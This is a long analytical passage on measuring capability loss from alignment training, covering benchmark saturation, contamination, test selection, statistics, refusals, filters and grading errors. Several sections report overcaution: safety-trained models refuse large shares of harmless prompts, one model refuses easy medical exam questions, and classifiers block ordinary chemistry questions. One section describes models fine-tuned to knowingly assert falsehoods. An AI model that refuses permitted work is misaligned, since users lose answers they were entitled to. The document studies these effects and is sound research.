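Rein thinks some Diamond questions probably contain mistakes. Two specialists can agree with a question's writer for the wrong reasons. He puts the share of sound questions between 74% and 100%, and guesses it is near the top of that range, though he has no measurement to support this.

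Rein also argues that mistakes don't make a test worthless. Suppose a quarter of the questions had wrong answer keys. A model that rose from 40% to 60% would still have learned some science. Further gains would become hard to interpret only above about 75%, so the mistakes would lower the test's usable ceiling. He cares more about whether the questions require the skill being tested. Test writers can easily get near-perfect agreement on a test by making it measure something less interesting.

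A model can score above such a ceiling if question writers' mistakes are predictable. One physics question misused a technical term and contained an error in a formula. One of the experts who checked it admitted to a careless mistake but still accepted the writer's answer, noting that a solver could have reached it by elimination. A physicist later told Rein that the answer was correct. Rein expects that as models improve, more of any further gain will come from predicting question writers' mistakes.

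*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) gives some idea of how many Diamond questions are doubtful. Land and Bikel collected the answers of 114 models to several tests, including 165 of the Diamond questions. On a sound question, stronger models should choose the answer marked correct more often than weaker ones. On six of the 165, or about 4%, stronger models chose it less often.

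Land and Bikel do not conclude that those six keys are wrong. The questions are too specialised for them to judge, and a strong model may be drawn to a plausible wrong option that a weak model, guessing at random, has no reason to favour. An expert could check the six. Six in 165 is equivalent to about seven in 198, roughly the number of questions the best models now miss, so disputed questions may account for much of the remaining room for improvement.

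Errors in the answer key matter less when comparing two models. *Lie to Me* (2026), a study of whether models' stated reasoning is honest, argues that such errors should not affect relative comparisons because every model faces the same questions. This is mostly right for a baseline and its aligned version, except on questions where stronger models are more likely to disagree with the key. On those questions, a weakened model could score higher. Six of them could hide a loss of at most 3 percentage points, and probably much less.

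### Scores in late 2026

GPQA Diamond lasted longer than most tests, which Burnham attributes to its expensive expert review. He dates its saturation, when the best models have almost nothing left to gain, to the winter of 2025, two years after its release. By May 2026, Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) called it "clearly saturated".

GPT-6 Astra leads the Artificial Analysis table for GPQA Diamond with 96.3%. Vals AI has archived the test and no longer runs it on new models. In its final table, dated 1 September 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview is first with 95.5%, and 31 of the 138 models score 89% or more.

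The lower part of the table is more useful. More than 40 models score between 50% and 75%, including many that people still use for research on alignment methods. Size doesn't reliably predict a model's score. For example, Qwen 3.8 27B, which is small enough for a university group to fine-tune, already scores 88.9%.

### How a ceiling hides a loss

A model that scores 96% misses about 8 of the 198 questions. Most of the others are well within its ability, so it can weaken considerably before it starts to miss them.

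Some direct evidence suggests that damage appears on hard questions first. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models that lost accuracy on GPQA after researchers fine-tuned them to have particular traits. Some of the loss came from unfinished answers, mostly on questions that were also hard for the original model. If almost nothing on the test is hard for a model, such damage has few places to show.

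The curve that Land and Bikel fit to each question makes the effect easier to quantify. It gives the probability P that a model answers correctly:

P = c + (d − c) · S( a · (θ − b) )

Here θ is the model's ability and b is the question's difficulty. S is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 as ability increases relative to difficulty, and a sets how steeply it rises. The floor c is the chance of guessing right, and the ceiling d is the chance that an extremely able model gives the answer marked correct. For a sound question with four options, c is about 0.25 and d is 1.

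The curve is steepest at 62.5%, halfway between floor and ceiling. The table below shows how much the same loss of ability (a fall of 0.3 in the quantity inside the S) lowers the scores of models that start at different points, if all the questions are equally difficult.

| Score before | Score after | Loss in points | Questions lost | A model near this score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 94.7% | 1.3 | 3 | GPT-6 Astra |
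| 90% | 87.1% | 2.9 | 6 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
| 80% | 75.3% | 4.7 | 9 | GPT-5 Mini |
| 70% | 64.5% | 5.5 | 11 | Qwen 3 (235B) |
| 60% | 54.5% | 5.5 | 11 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| 50% | 45.3% | 4.7 | 9 | Llama 3.3 (70B) |
| 40% | 36.7% | 3.3 | 7 | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| 30% | 28.8% | 1.2 | 2 | GPT-3.5 |

*Calculated from the curve used by Land and Bikel, with c = 0.25 and d = 1. The example models come from the tables of Vals AI and Artificial Analysis.*

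The same damage lowers a mid-range model's score by about 11 questions and a leading model's by about 3. The test is most sensitive when a model scores between roughly 50% and 75%. It is also poor at detecting damage in the lowest-scoring models, because a model that is mostly guessing gets few answers right through ability.

Real questions differ in difficulty, which flattens the pattern somewhat, and scores near the top vary less by chance, which partly offsets the lost sensitivity. Disputed questions reduce sensitivity further. If the top models can never match the key on seven of the questions, a model at 96% is answering all but one of the other 191 correctly, and a small loss in capability would hardly show in its score.

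A developer can bring a model's score down from the ceiling by limiting its thinking. *The Metanym Game* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 80.8% with its thinking budget set to zero, about 15 points below its result at Vals AI. This restores some sensitivity, but it would miss any damage to the long chains of thought, where Huang and colleagues looked for the safety tax.

Removing the answer options also makes the test harder. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) compares eleven models on the same Diamond questions with and without the options. Without them, average accuracy fell from 66% to 51%, and the best model's fell from 91% to 77%. Guessing explains most of the fall in the average, because a model that knows 51% of the answers and guesses the rest from four options would score about 63%. For the best model, the same calculation gives only 83%, so it must also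 have been using the options to eliminate wrong answers or check its work. However, open answers have to be graded by other AI models, which make mistakes.

### Memorised answers

The GPQA questions are public, so a model's training data may include them and their answers. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) does not reproduce or even paraphrase any question because of the risk of leakage. But other pages about the test, including those of Vals AI and Inspect Evals, print a sample question with its options.

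Contamination of this kind raises the scores of both a model and its aligned version, since they share pretraining data, but it can still distort the difference between those scores in either direction.

Suppose a baseline model can work out 60% of the questions and has memorised the answers to another 10%. Ignoring lucky guesses on the rest, it scores 70%. Alignment training then leaves its reasoning untouched but makes it forget the memorised answers. It guesses a quarter of those questions correctly and scores 62.5%. The developer sees the 7.5-point fall and wrongly concludes that the model has become worse at science. Memorisation can also hide a real decline. If the model has memorised answers to questions it could once have worked out, it may keep those answers while its ability declines, and its score will not change.

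How often either happens on GPQA Diamond is unknown. One way to check whether a model has memorised a test is to look at questions with wrong answer keys, because a model that memorised the test will repeat the wrong answers, while one that knows the subject should disagree with them. On tests of human preferences, Land and Bikel found one model that agreed with suspected wrong keys 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. They treat this as a reason to inspect the model's training data rather than as proof of memorisation, since a model could share a test's biases without having seen it. The six doubtful questions on GPQA Diamond are too few for this method to work well.

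Rewritten versions of the questions, with different numbers or details, are more promising for measuring an alignment tax. The developer can run the baseline and the aligned model on both the original and rewritten questions. Forgetting memorized answers should lower the aligned model's score more on the originals than on the rewritten versions, while a loss of real ability should lower both scores by about the same amount.

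### When to rely on the score

The deciding factor is the baseline's score under the settings the developer will use:

- **From about 40% to 80%**, GPQA Diamond is informative. Many smaller and older open models fall in this range, as do some larger ones at a checkpoint before their reasoning training.
- **From 80% to 90%**, it still registers a loss, but by the top of this range the loss looks only about half as large as it would in the middle.
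- **Above 90%**, it serves only as an alarm for gross damage.
- **Below about 35%**, the model is too close to guessing, and an easier test will reveal more.

By this rule, Huang and colleagues measured their 7-point loss on a suitable model, since their baseline scored 58.6%. OpenAI's follow-up on alignment documents used a model similar to o4-mini, which scores 74.5% in Vals AI's tests, so its null result is more informative than one from a current flagship would be. But the 6.9-billion-parameter models of Tice and colleagues scored only around 50% on MMLU, which is much easier, so they would probably have scored close to chance on GPQA Diamond.

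GPQA Diamond detects only severe damage at this level, but it is still worth running because it costs little. On the curve above, a model that falls from 96% to 90% has lost as much ability as one that falls from 70% to 52%. A developer whose model stays at 96% can rule out a loss that large, but needs a harder test to rule out anything smaller.

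## Choosing tests to run alongside GPQA Diamond

A developer who claims that alignment training preserved general capabilities needs a set of tests covering different abilities. InstructGPT's performance losses differed widely from test to test, so one score is a poor guide to the others. A harder science test would solve the ceiling problem but still measure only science.

### Knowledge intact, instruction following damaged

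In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the open model Qwen3.6-27B to assert things it had good reason to think false. This is roughly the opposite of alignment training, but they also had to show that their models were still capable, because a damaged model can give answers that look misaligned.

They ran this check on models trained about one of two facts, Britain's vote to leave the EU or Germany's legalisation of cannabis. For each fact there were three arms:

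- In the true control, the training answers described what happened.
- In the instructed-false arm, the team told the model writing the answers to be wrong about the topic and never admit it. It would write, for example, that Remain had won by 52% to 48%.
- In the immersive-false arm, the team gave it a coherent story in which the false version was true.

The team deleted these instructions before fine-tuning, so the models trained only on questions and answers.

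The tests were MMLU (1,140 questions), IFEval (541 prompts) and StrongREJECT, which measures how far a model helps with 313 harmful requests. MMLU scores stayed within about a point of the original model's in every arm. On IFEval, the instructed-false models scored five to eight points below their true controls, which scored somewhat below the original model. StrongREJECT scores stayed close to zero and showed no consistent pattern.

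The loss in the controls may come from style. The deleted instructions also set the style of each answer, for example by banning preambles and brackets, so the models learned to write in styles that no user had requested. But the controls had the same style rules, so style probably didn't cause the further five to eight points. Each arm had only one training run, so the size of the effect is uncertain, though it appeared for both facts.

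The team scored MMLU using the probability the model gave to each answer letter. The model didn't have to write anything, so this test could not detect damage to its writing, and a developer who ran only MMLU would have reported no loss.

Published claims sometimes rest on such narrow evidence. In *Bioalignment*, Northen and Wang (2026) trained two small models on biology papers to make them favour biological solutions to engineering problems. They reported no loss of general capabilities, citing MMLU, HellaSwag and ARC. All three are multiple-choice tests, so a loss like the one on IFEval could have gone unnoticed.

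### Abilities to cover

The table lists tests on which leading models still have room to improve. The scores come from Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* and from Artificial Analysis, whose *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* also gives most of the task counts.

| Ability | Test | Tasks | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, with other subjects | Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | 2,500 | Claude Fable 5 55.5%, Claude Opus 5 54.9% |
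| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 132 | Claude Fable 5.2 49.1%, GPT-6 Astra 42.8% |
| Long documents | AA-Briefcase v1.1 | 91 | Claude Fable 5.2 66.1%, GPT-6 Astra 52.0% |
| Tool use and instruction following | AutomationBench | 657 | Gemini 4 Carbon 53.9%, Claude Fable 5.2 51.4% |
| Calibration | AA-Omniscience | 3,000 | Claude Fable 5.1 67.2% correct |

*AA-Briefcase scores are the share of grading criteria met. The AutomationBench count is for Artificial Analysis' private set.*

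**Mathematics** is at risk because one wrong step can spoil a long calculation, so a slight loss of reliability has a large effect. For a flagship model, the mathematics questions in Humanity's Last Exam are now a better choice than the hardest tier of FrontierMath, once the obvious choice. Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on that tier in early 2026, while Claude Fable 5 reached 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives that model's score as 97.6%.

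That exam, which Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Humanity's Last Exam*, also covers the sciences and humanities. Scores still have room to rise, since Claude Fable 5 leads Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam* page with 55.5%. Scores with tools such as web search are higher, and rose nearly nine points in one release, from 65.6% for Claude Fable 5.1 to 74.2% for Fable 5.2. At that rate, they will soon have little room left. The version without tools is better for measuring an alignment tax, because the questions are public and a model with web access might find the answers.

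Artificial Analysis now uses HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Half test knowledge and half test reasoning, so the set could help a developer judge which of the two has declined.

Outsiders testing a commercial model on science should also check which model answers each question. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Claude Fable 5, the model's safety filters sent about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions, to the older Claude Opus 4.8.

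**Coding** is at risk because alignment data are mostly prose conversations, which do little to maintain the ability to write code that runs. FrontierCode 2.0 tests whether a model can write changes to real open-source projects that a maintainer would accept. Its tasks are private, but anyone can run Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has 66 tasks. GPT-6 Astra scores 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0.

**Instruction following** gets worse if a model learns a preferred style so firmly that the style overrides the user's request. IFBench, a newer test related to IFEval, has 294 prompts built around 58 kinds of requirement that differ from those in common training sets. AutomationBench tests the same ability over longer tasks, in which the model must complete its objectives without breaking stated or implied limits.

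**Long documents** rarely appear in alignment data, so a model could lose the ability to use information from thousands of words earlier without affecting its training reward. Frontier models already get nearly perfect scores on retrieval tests. On one of OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra scores 100% at lengths of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% at up to a million. AA-Briefcase is harder because the model has to produce business documents from thousands of source files. GDP.pdf is a public alternative, with 100 tasks based on 4,592 pages of professional documents. An answer passes only if it meets every criterion.

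Tool-use tests make small capability losses visible because errors accumulate across steps. A model that completes each step correctly 99% of the time gets through 50 steps without an error 61% of the time. If its reliability per step falls to 98.5%, that figure drops to 47%.

A test that leaves more room for improvement is not always more useful. On Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a test of tax work, the best model passes only 10.8% of attempts. A score that low has little room to fall, so the test would be nearly as insensitive to lost capability as one on which the model scores 95%.

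**Calibration**, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, got worse in GPT-4 after RLHF while exam scores held steady. A developer can measure it on almost any test by prompting the model to rate its confidence in each answer. A model that gives 90% confidence on a group of answers and gets 60% of them right is overconfident by 30 points. Phan and colleagues found calibration errors above 70% when they released their exam. AA-Omniscience measures a related skill, declining to answer when the model doesn't have the correct answer. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 attempted an answer to 72.6% of the questions it failed to answer correctly.

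**Variety of output** can shrink because preference training makes favoured answers more likely and the rest less likely. This also makes best-of-n sampling less useful, since choosing among near-identical answers gains nothing. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations*, a catalogue of current tests, includes no test of variety, but a developer can compare a model's success rate on one attempt with its success rate over several. On SRE-Bench, a test of analysing compiled software, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If alignment training leaves the one-attempt rate unchanged but lowers the four-attempt rate, the model's attempts have probably become more alike. Many tests already require several attempts per task, so this check may require no extra runs.

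### What counts as held-out

A test is held-out if it shares no questions, format or skill with the training data. Developers often call a test held-out if its questions were absent from training, which is a much weaker condition.

The most familiar problem is questions shared between a test and the training data. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which asks a model to turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that models might have seen these vulnerabilities in training, so it built another version from vulnerabilities published in the previous three months, on which Astra scored 39.0%. The newer tasks may also be harder, so prior exposure may not explain the whole gap. Phan and colleagues kept some of their exam questions private to detect this kind of overfitting.

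A *format* shared between the test and the training data is easier to miss. In another experiment, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues trained models on questions from the training portion of GSM8K, the school maths test. Their control model learned from correct answers, which they had asked for in "a few short lines of working". The GSM8K test questions differ from the training questions but have the same style and difficulty. A good score on them would reflect practice at short word problems, even if the model had become worse at longer mathematics. The team avoided this problem by checking capabilities with MMLU and IFEval.

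An alignment data mix can end up containing a test's training questions in the same way. Suppose a developer worries about forgetting and wants to add ordinary maths problems to the safety conversations. The developer uses GSM8K's training questions because they are free and already have answers. Later, a colleague evaluates the model on GSM8K, finds no loss and reports that mathematical ability survived. To prevent this, the developer should record the origin of every dataset in the mix, including the questions used to prompt any model that generated data. If those records include a test's training questions, the developer should drop that test from the evaluation set.

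Shared *skill* matters most when alignment training aims at something the test rewards. AutomationBench, as Artificial Analysis runs it, gives no credit for a task if the model breaks a limit. A model trained to be careful could therefore score higher without getting better at the work, which could hide a loss of competence. Reporting completed objectives separately from broken limits avoids this. Honesty training has a similar effect on AA-Omniscience if it teaches a model to say it doesn't know.

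Northen and Wang trained their models on scientific text, and MMLU and ARC both contain science questions. The models could have learned enough biology to offset a loss on other parts of those tests.

Strictly held-out tests don't exist for every ability. Nearly all alignment training involves following instructions, for example. The developer can still test instruction following, because a drop in the score would be informative. An unchanged score is weaker evidence that the ability was preserved, since the training may have prepared the model for the test.

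### Matching difficulty to the model

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are too close to distinguish and are near the highest score observed. By their index, 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks were highly or very highly saturated. Benchmarks with larger test sets tended to be less saturated, while keeping the questions private made little difference.

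Whether a test is suitable depends on which models are being compared. A test that no longer separates flagships may still suit a small open model, while one that does separate them may be too hard for it. Gemini 3.8 Flash scores 95.3% on GPQA Diamond but 19.1% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, so a test of intermediate difficulty would suit it better.

The S-shaped curve from the previous section is steepest halfway between the guessing floor and a perfect score. On tests where guessing doesn't help, the most informative questions are therefore those the model gets right about half the time.

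A developer can build a suitable test by running a model several times on a large collection of questions and keeping those of medium difficulty. But reusing those runs to calculate the baseline score biases it.

Suppose the baseline answers 800 questions correctly 90% of the time and another 200 correctly 50% of the time. The developer runs each question four times and keeps those with exactly two right answers. About 75 of the harder questions and 39 of the easier ones qualify. The baseline's score on the selected questions is 50%, because it answered each one correctly in two of four runs. On a fresh run it would score about 64%, because its bad luck on the easier questions would not repeat. An aligned model with the same ability would also score about 64% and appear to have gained 14 points.

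Running the baseline again removes this error, but selecting the questions it finds hard can still favor the aligned model. For example, two equally able models might each find 200 of 1,000 questions hard, with only 150 in common. Each gets its hard questions right half the time and never misses the others. If the developer selects the baseline's 200 hard questions, the baseline averages 50% on them, however often it is run. The aligned model averages 62.5%, because it finds 50 of them easy.

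The safer choice is to select questions with a third model of similar ability, then test both arms on them in new runs. When the baseline is a compute-matched control, the checkpoint from which both arms started is a natural candidate for the third model. If that checkpoint is the baseline, a model from another developer will do.

When Phan and colleagues built Humanity's Last Exam, they discarded questions that existing models could answer, which lowered those models' scores on it. This selection effect should not matter much when comparing two newer models that had no part in the selection.

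### Why an average is not enough

If six scores stay the same and a seventh falls by 14 points, the average falls by only two. Weighting can hide a drop even more. AutomationBench counts for 5% of Artificial Analysis' overall index, so a 20-point drop on it would lower the index by only one point.

Gains can also cancel losses within one test. Between Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, accuracy on AA-Omniscience rose from 65.4% to 67.2%. But among questions the model didn't answer correctly, the share it answered wrongly instead of declining to answer rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. As a share of all questions, right and wrong answers each increased by about 1.8 points, so the combined score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, stayed level. A user who relies on the model to decline when it doesn't have the answer would still notice the change.

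Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) similarly argue in *EvalSafetyGap* that safety evaluations should report capability, robustness and governance separately. A developer measuring an alignment tax should publish every score in the set and use an average only as a supplement.

The developer should also fix the set of tests before seeing any results. Suppose alignment training lowers performance by one point on each of twelve tests, and chance moves each measured difference by about two points either way. If the developer reports only the six most favourable results, they will show an average gain of about half a point. This can happen without any intent to cheat, because it is easy to find a reason why a test with a bad result was unsuitable. A dated list of tests, versions, settings and planned comparisons lets readers see any later changes.

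### Correcting for many tests

Running more tests makes it more likely that chance alone will produce an apparent loss. Researchers usually call a difference significant if its p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large when training has no effect, is below 5%. With eight independent tests and no real change, there is a 34% chance that at least one will show a significant difference.

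The Holm–Bonferroni method, which Northen and Wang used for their alignment results, keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. It works as follows for eight tests:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/8, or about 0.006, the next with 0.05/7, then 0.05/6, and so on.
3. Stop at the first one that is above its threshold. Only the differences before it count as significant.

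If the three smallest p-values are 0.004, 0.015 and 0.03, only the first passes. The second is above its threshold of about 0.007, so the method stops there.

This correction is right for showing that alignment training caused a loss, but it is risky for showing that it did not, because each additional test makes the thresholds stricter. A developer could add irrelevant tests until a real loss no longer counted as significant. The two losses that missed the corrected thresholds remain unresolved, and the developer should investigate them with more data.

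A developer should claim that alignment training preserved capabilities only if every test rules out a loss larger than a margin fixed in advance. The developer then doesn't need to correct for running multiple tests, because one failure is enough to block the claim. But a harmless method may fail by chance. If each of eight independent tests has a 90% chance of clearing a harmless method, all eight will clear it only 43% of the time. A few large, precise tests, one for each important ability, therefore serve the developer better than many small ones.

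## Separating lost ability from refusals, format and short reasoning

A lower score after alignment training can mean that the model has lost the ability to answer some questions, that it declines to answer them, or that it answers in a form the grading program misreads. The total score looks the same in each case, so a developer has to examine the individual answers before reporting a loss of ability.

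### Refusals

Suppose a baseline gets 120 of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions right, a score of 60.6%. After alignment training, the model gets 108 right and 76 wrong, and refuses the other 14. Its accuracy over all the questions is 54.5%, about six points lower. Over the 184 questions it answered, its accuracy is 58.7%, about two points lower than the baseline's score.

Neither figure measures the change in ability. Accuracy over all questions counts every refusal as an inability to answer. Accuracy over answered questions compares the aligned model's score on 184 questions with the baseline's score on 198, and dropping questions changes the difficulty of the test. If a model's ability hasn't changed but it starts refusing 14 questions it used to get wrong, it scores 120 out of 184, or 65.2%, and seems to have gained almost five points. If it instead refuses 14 questions it used to get right,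 it seems to have lost three points.

Scoring the baseline on only the 184 questions that the aligned model answered shows how much of the fall comes from refusals. If the baseline got 11 of the 14 refused questions right, it got 109 of the others right, compared with 108 for the aligned model, so refusals explain 11 of the 12 lost answers. If it got only 4 of the 14 right, it got 116 of the others right, and the aligned model lost eight answers for some other reason, possibly chance. The totals alone show only that the aligned model gives 12 fewer right answers, and refusals could account for anywhere from none to all of that difference.

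Safety training can make a model refuse many more harmless prompts. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) compares a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with two safety-trained versions of it. On harmless prompts from XSTest, a test of excessive caution, the original model refused 1.6%, while the safety-trained versions refused 41.2% and 36.4%.

Models sometimes refuse easy questions. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) recorded refusals separately from wrong answers. On MedQA, which has questions like those in the US medical licensing exam, Claude Fable 5 scored 79.7% over all questions and 96.6% over those it answered. Three other models all correctly answered 215 of the 258 questions that Fable 5 refused or got wrong, so most of the refused questions were easy. On PubMedQA, which asks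 about medical research papers, the other models all correctly answered only about a third of the questions that Fable 5 refused or got wrong. Okonkwo and colleagues compared Fable 5's 81.3% on the 800 PubMedQA questions it answered with the other models' 72–77% on all 1,000. This could overstate Fable 5's advantage, and scoring every model on the same 800 questions would have avoided the problem.

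Refusals also cluster by subject. In *BioFirewall* (2026), a study of AI screening of genetic sequences, Claude Opus 4.8 declined to assess 76% of toxin sequences and 7% of harmless ones. If a model refuses mainly biology and chemistry questions on GPQA Diamond, its score on the rest largely reflects physics. Reporting each subject separately makes this imbalance visible.

Programs that count refusals make mistakes too. They usually search for phrases such as "I cannot". *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) examined 67 responses that such a filter had flagged and found that 63 were refusals. In the other four, the phrase appeared in the middle of a real answer. GPQA Diamond is small enough for a developer to read every flagged response.

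### Filters outside the model

Some refusals come from safeguards outside the model rather than from its weights. Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as two configurations of one model, with extra safeguards on Fable 5. Those safeguards include classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check requests for dangerous content. When a classifier flags a request, the system blocks it or passes it to a less capable model.

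According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond at Vals AI when Claude Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 refused. When Vals AI counted those refusals as failures, the score was 55.56%. The difference is about 74 questions, more than a third of the test. The lower score is therefore a poor measure of what the model knows, and the higher one partly measures a different model. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) gives the 93.18% and lists GPQA among the tests that this substitution mainly affected. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own figure was 94%.

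Filters may also block hard questions more often than easy ones, which inflates accuracy on the questions that are answered. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that Anthropic's filter wrongly blocked 1.5% of MMLU's chemistry questions but 26% of GPQA's. The paper attributes this to the filter's difficulty in judging complex technical content.

A developer can usually tell a filter's block from the model's own refusal by checking the full response record, which includes a stop reason, a code for why the output ended. Okonkwo and colleagues recorded 305 refusals by Fable 5 on one specialist medical exam. In 266, the text was empty, which suggests that a filter acted before the model wrote anything. The system blocked the other 39 even though they contained substantial clinical reasoning. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), a test built from biology research tasks, also separates the two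 sources. In most of its set-ups, filters caused more refusals than the models did.

A filter can also change while the model stays the same. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, and *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) later announced an update that cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Scores from before and after the update are not comparable unless the tester accounts for refusals. Developers can test the model with the filter off. Outsiders can publish one score that includes tasks where other models helped and another that counts those tasks as failures, as Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) does for several tests. On SRE Bench, Fable 5.1 scored 22.9% by the first method and 10.7% by the second.

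### When a refusal is part of the tax

A claim about how useful a product is should count refusals as failures, because a chemistry student whose ordinary exam question is refused gets no answer, even if the model could have answered correctly. GPQA Diamond consists of exam questions, so nearly every refusal on it is a mistake from the user's point of view.

A refusal is not evidence that training damaged the model's knowledge or reasoning. A low score caused by refusals also doesn't show that the model lacks dangerous knowledge, because someone who gets around the refusals can use whatever ability is left.

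Blocks by a filter outside the model are a downside of making a product safe, but they don't count as an alignment tax here because training didn't cause them.

### Answers the grader misreads

Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, checked how reliably a pattern-matching program grades the answers of 36 models on 15 tests. They told each model to end with "Final answer:" followed by its answer, then compared the program's verdicts with those of a strong AI judge, which human raters agreed with 97.5% of the time. The program's verdict matched the judge's for only 68% of answers on GPQA, but for at least 88% on each of the other multiple-choice tests.

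Averaged over the multiple-choice tests, pattern matching lowered Qwen-3 32B's score by 23.8 points and left Gemma-3 27B's almost unchanged. Only 0.5 of those points came from answers the program could not find. The rest came from answers it found but compared wrongly with the key, so a developer who counts only unreadable answers would miss nearly all of the error.

Such mismatches can arise when a model writes the letter and the option's text, but the program accepts only the letter. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) reports an extreme case from a cybersecurity test, in which one model scored 0.3% when its answers had to match the key exactly and 80.0% when only the beginning had to match. Alignment training often changes how a model phrases its answers, so it can create or remove these mismatches without affecting ability.

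Grading the same responses by a second method reveals the problem. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) describes using an AI judge to extract the answer letter, with pattern matching as a backup. This produced a valid score for 99.9% of responses. The study excluded refusals and unreadable answers together, but measuring an alignment tax requires counting them separately.

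The **chat template**, the set of markers showing where the user's message ends and the model's answer begins, can cause a similar loss. If alignment training used one template and the test uses another, the aligned model receives input in a format it wasn't trained on, and its answers may get worse. Each model needs the template it was trained with, even when the models share a test script. Printing one complete prompt and comparing it with a training example is enough to catch a mismatch.

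**Option order** matters because models can favour certain positions. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) notes that the GPQA Diamond source file always stores the correct answer first. Some testing software keeps it there, as option A, according to *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025). In that paper's experiments on option order and the correct answer's position, scores mostly moved by more than five points.

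For example, suppose a model has to guess on 80 questions and the right answer is always A. A baseline that picks A in 35% of its guesses gets 28 right. If alignment training removes this preference, the model gets 20 right, and its GPQA Diamond score drops by four points although it knows just as much. Shuffling the options prevents this, provided both models see the same shuffled order. Averaging over several orders is better still. *Judging the Judges* (2026) uses ten orders for each question, and a tuned 4-billion-parameter model's advantage over its base version was 2.9 points, smaller than with a single order.

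### How closely two careful tests agree

With careful settings, the effect of all these choices can be small. Epoch AI's comparison, which reran GPQA Diamond on models from eight developers, gives an idea of its size.

| Model | Reported score | Epoch AI's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 |
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 |
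| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 |

*Scores in percent. Mistral did not report a score, so Epoch AI used one from an outside tester that the company had endorsed.*

The average absolute difference is 1.4 points. A difference would need to be about four to six points to be statistically significant, so the comparison cannot rule out a small upward bias in developers' figures.

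Two testers can get different GPQA Diamond scores for the same model. Anthropic reported 65% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI got an average of 55% over 16 runs and suspects that the settings differed. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* lists ways such gaps arise when testers use an open model through another company's servers. Some companies cut answers off earlier than advertised, and one ignored the setting for how hard the model should reason. A developer who runs the baseline and the aligned model through different services could mistake such a fault for an alignment tax.

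### Reasoning that stops too soon

Every test run sets a cap on the number of tokens a model may write. If a reasoning model reaches the cap before it gives an answer, the grader usually marks the question wrong. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Qwen3-8B scored 51.6% on school maths problems from GSM8K with a cap of 256 tokens, which cut off 59% of its answers. Raising the cap to 1,024 tokens increased the score to 93.2% and reduced the share of answers cut off to 0.2%.

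*The Metanym Game* first ran Gemini 3.1 Pro on GPQA Diamond with a cap of 2,048 tokens. The model got 82 questions right, but 103 of its responses contained no readable answer. Its accuracy on the other 95 was 86%. Retries of the unreadable responses succeeded no more often than the first pass, so those questions were probably no easier than the others.

No single token cap suits every model. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), a cap of 32,768 tokens cut off only 0.2% of GPQA Diamond answers from two reasoning models. But Epoch AI found that OpenAI's open model gpt-oss 120B needs more than about 32,000 tokens. If alignment training makes a model reason longer, a cap that was adequate for the baseline can cut off the trained model's answers and produce an apparent alignment tax. Verma recommends checking how often answers hit the cap before trusting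 any score.

Alignment training can also make a model reason less than it is able to. Safety examples often consist of a harmful request and a brief refusal, with little or no reasoning, and the model may then reason just as little on physics problems. This may be one reason Huang and colleagues' short, direct refusals did more damage than their longer examples. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that short reasoning in the safety examples improved safety about as much as long reasoning. Examples with no reasoning either failed to improve safety or made the model's reasoning worse.

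Shorter reasoning alone does not prove that a model has lost ability. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports that a cap of 2,048 tokens cut Qwen3-4B's average score on four tests from 62.4% to 31.9%. Versions trained to be concise used about as many tokens as the capped model but stayed within 1.4 points of the original score.

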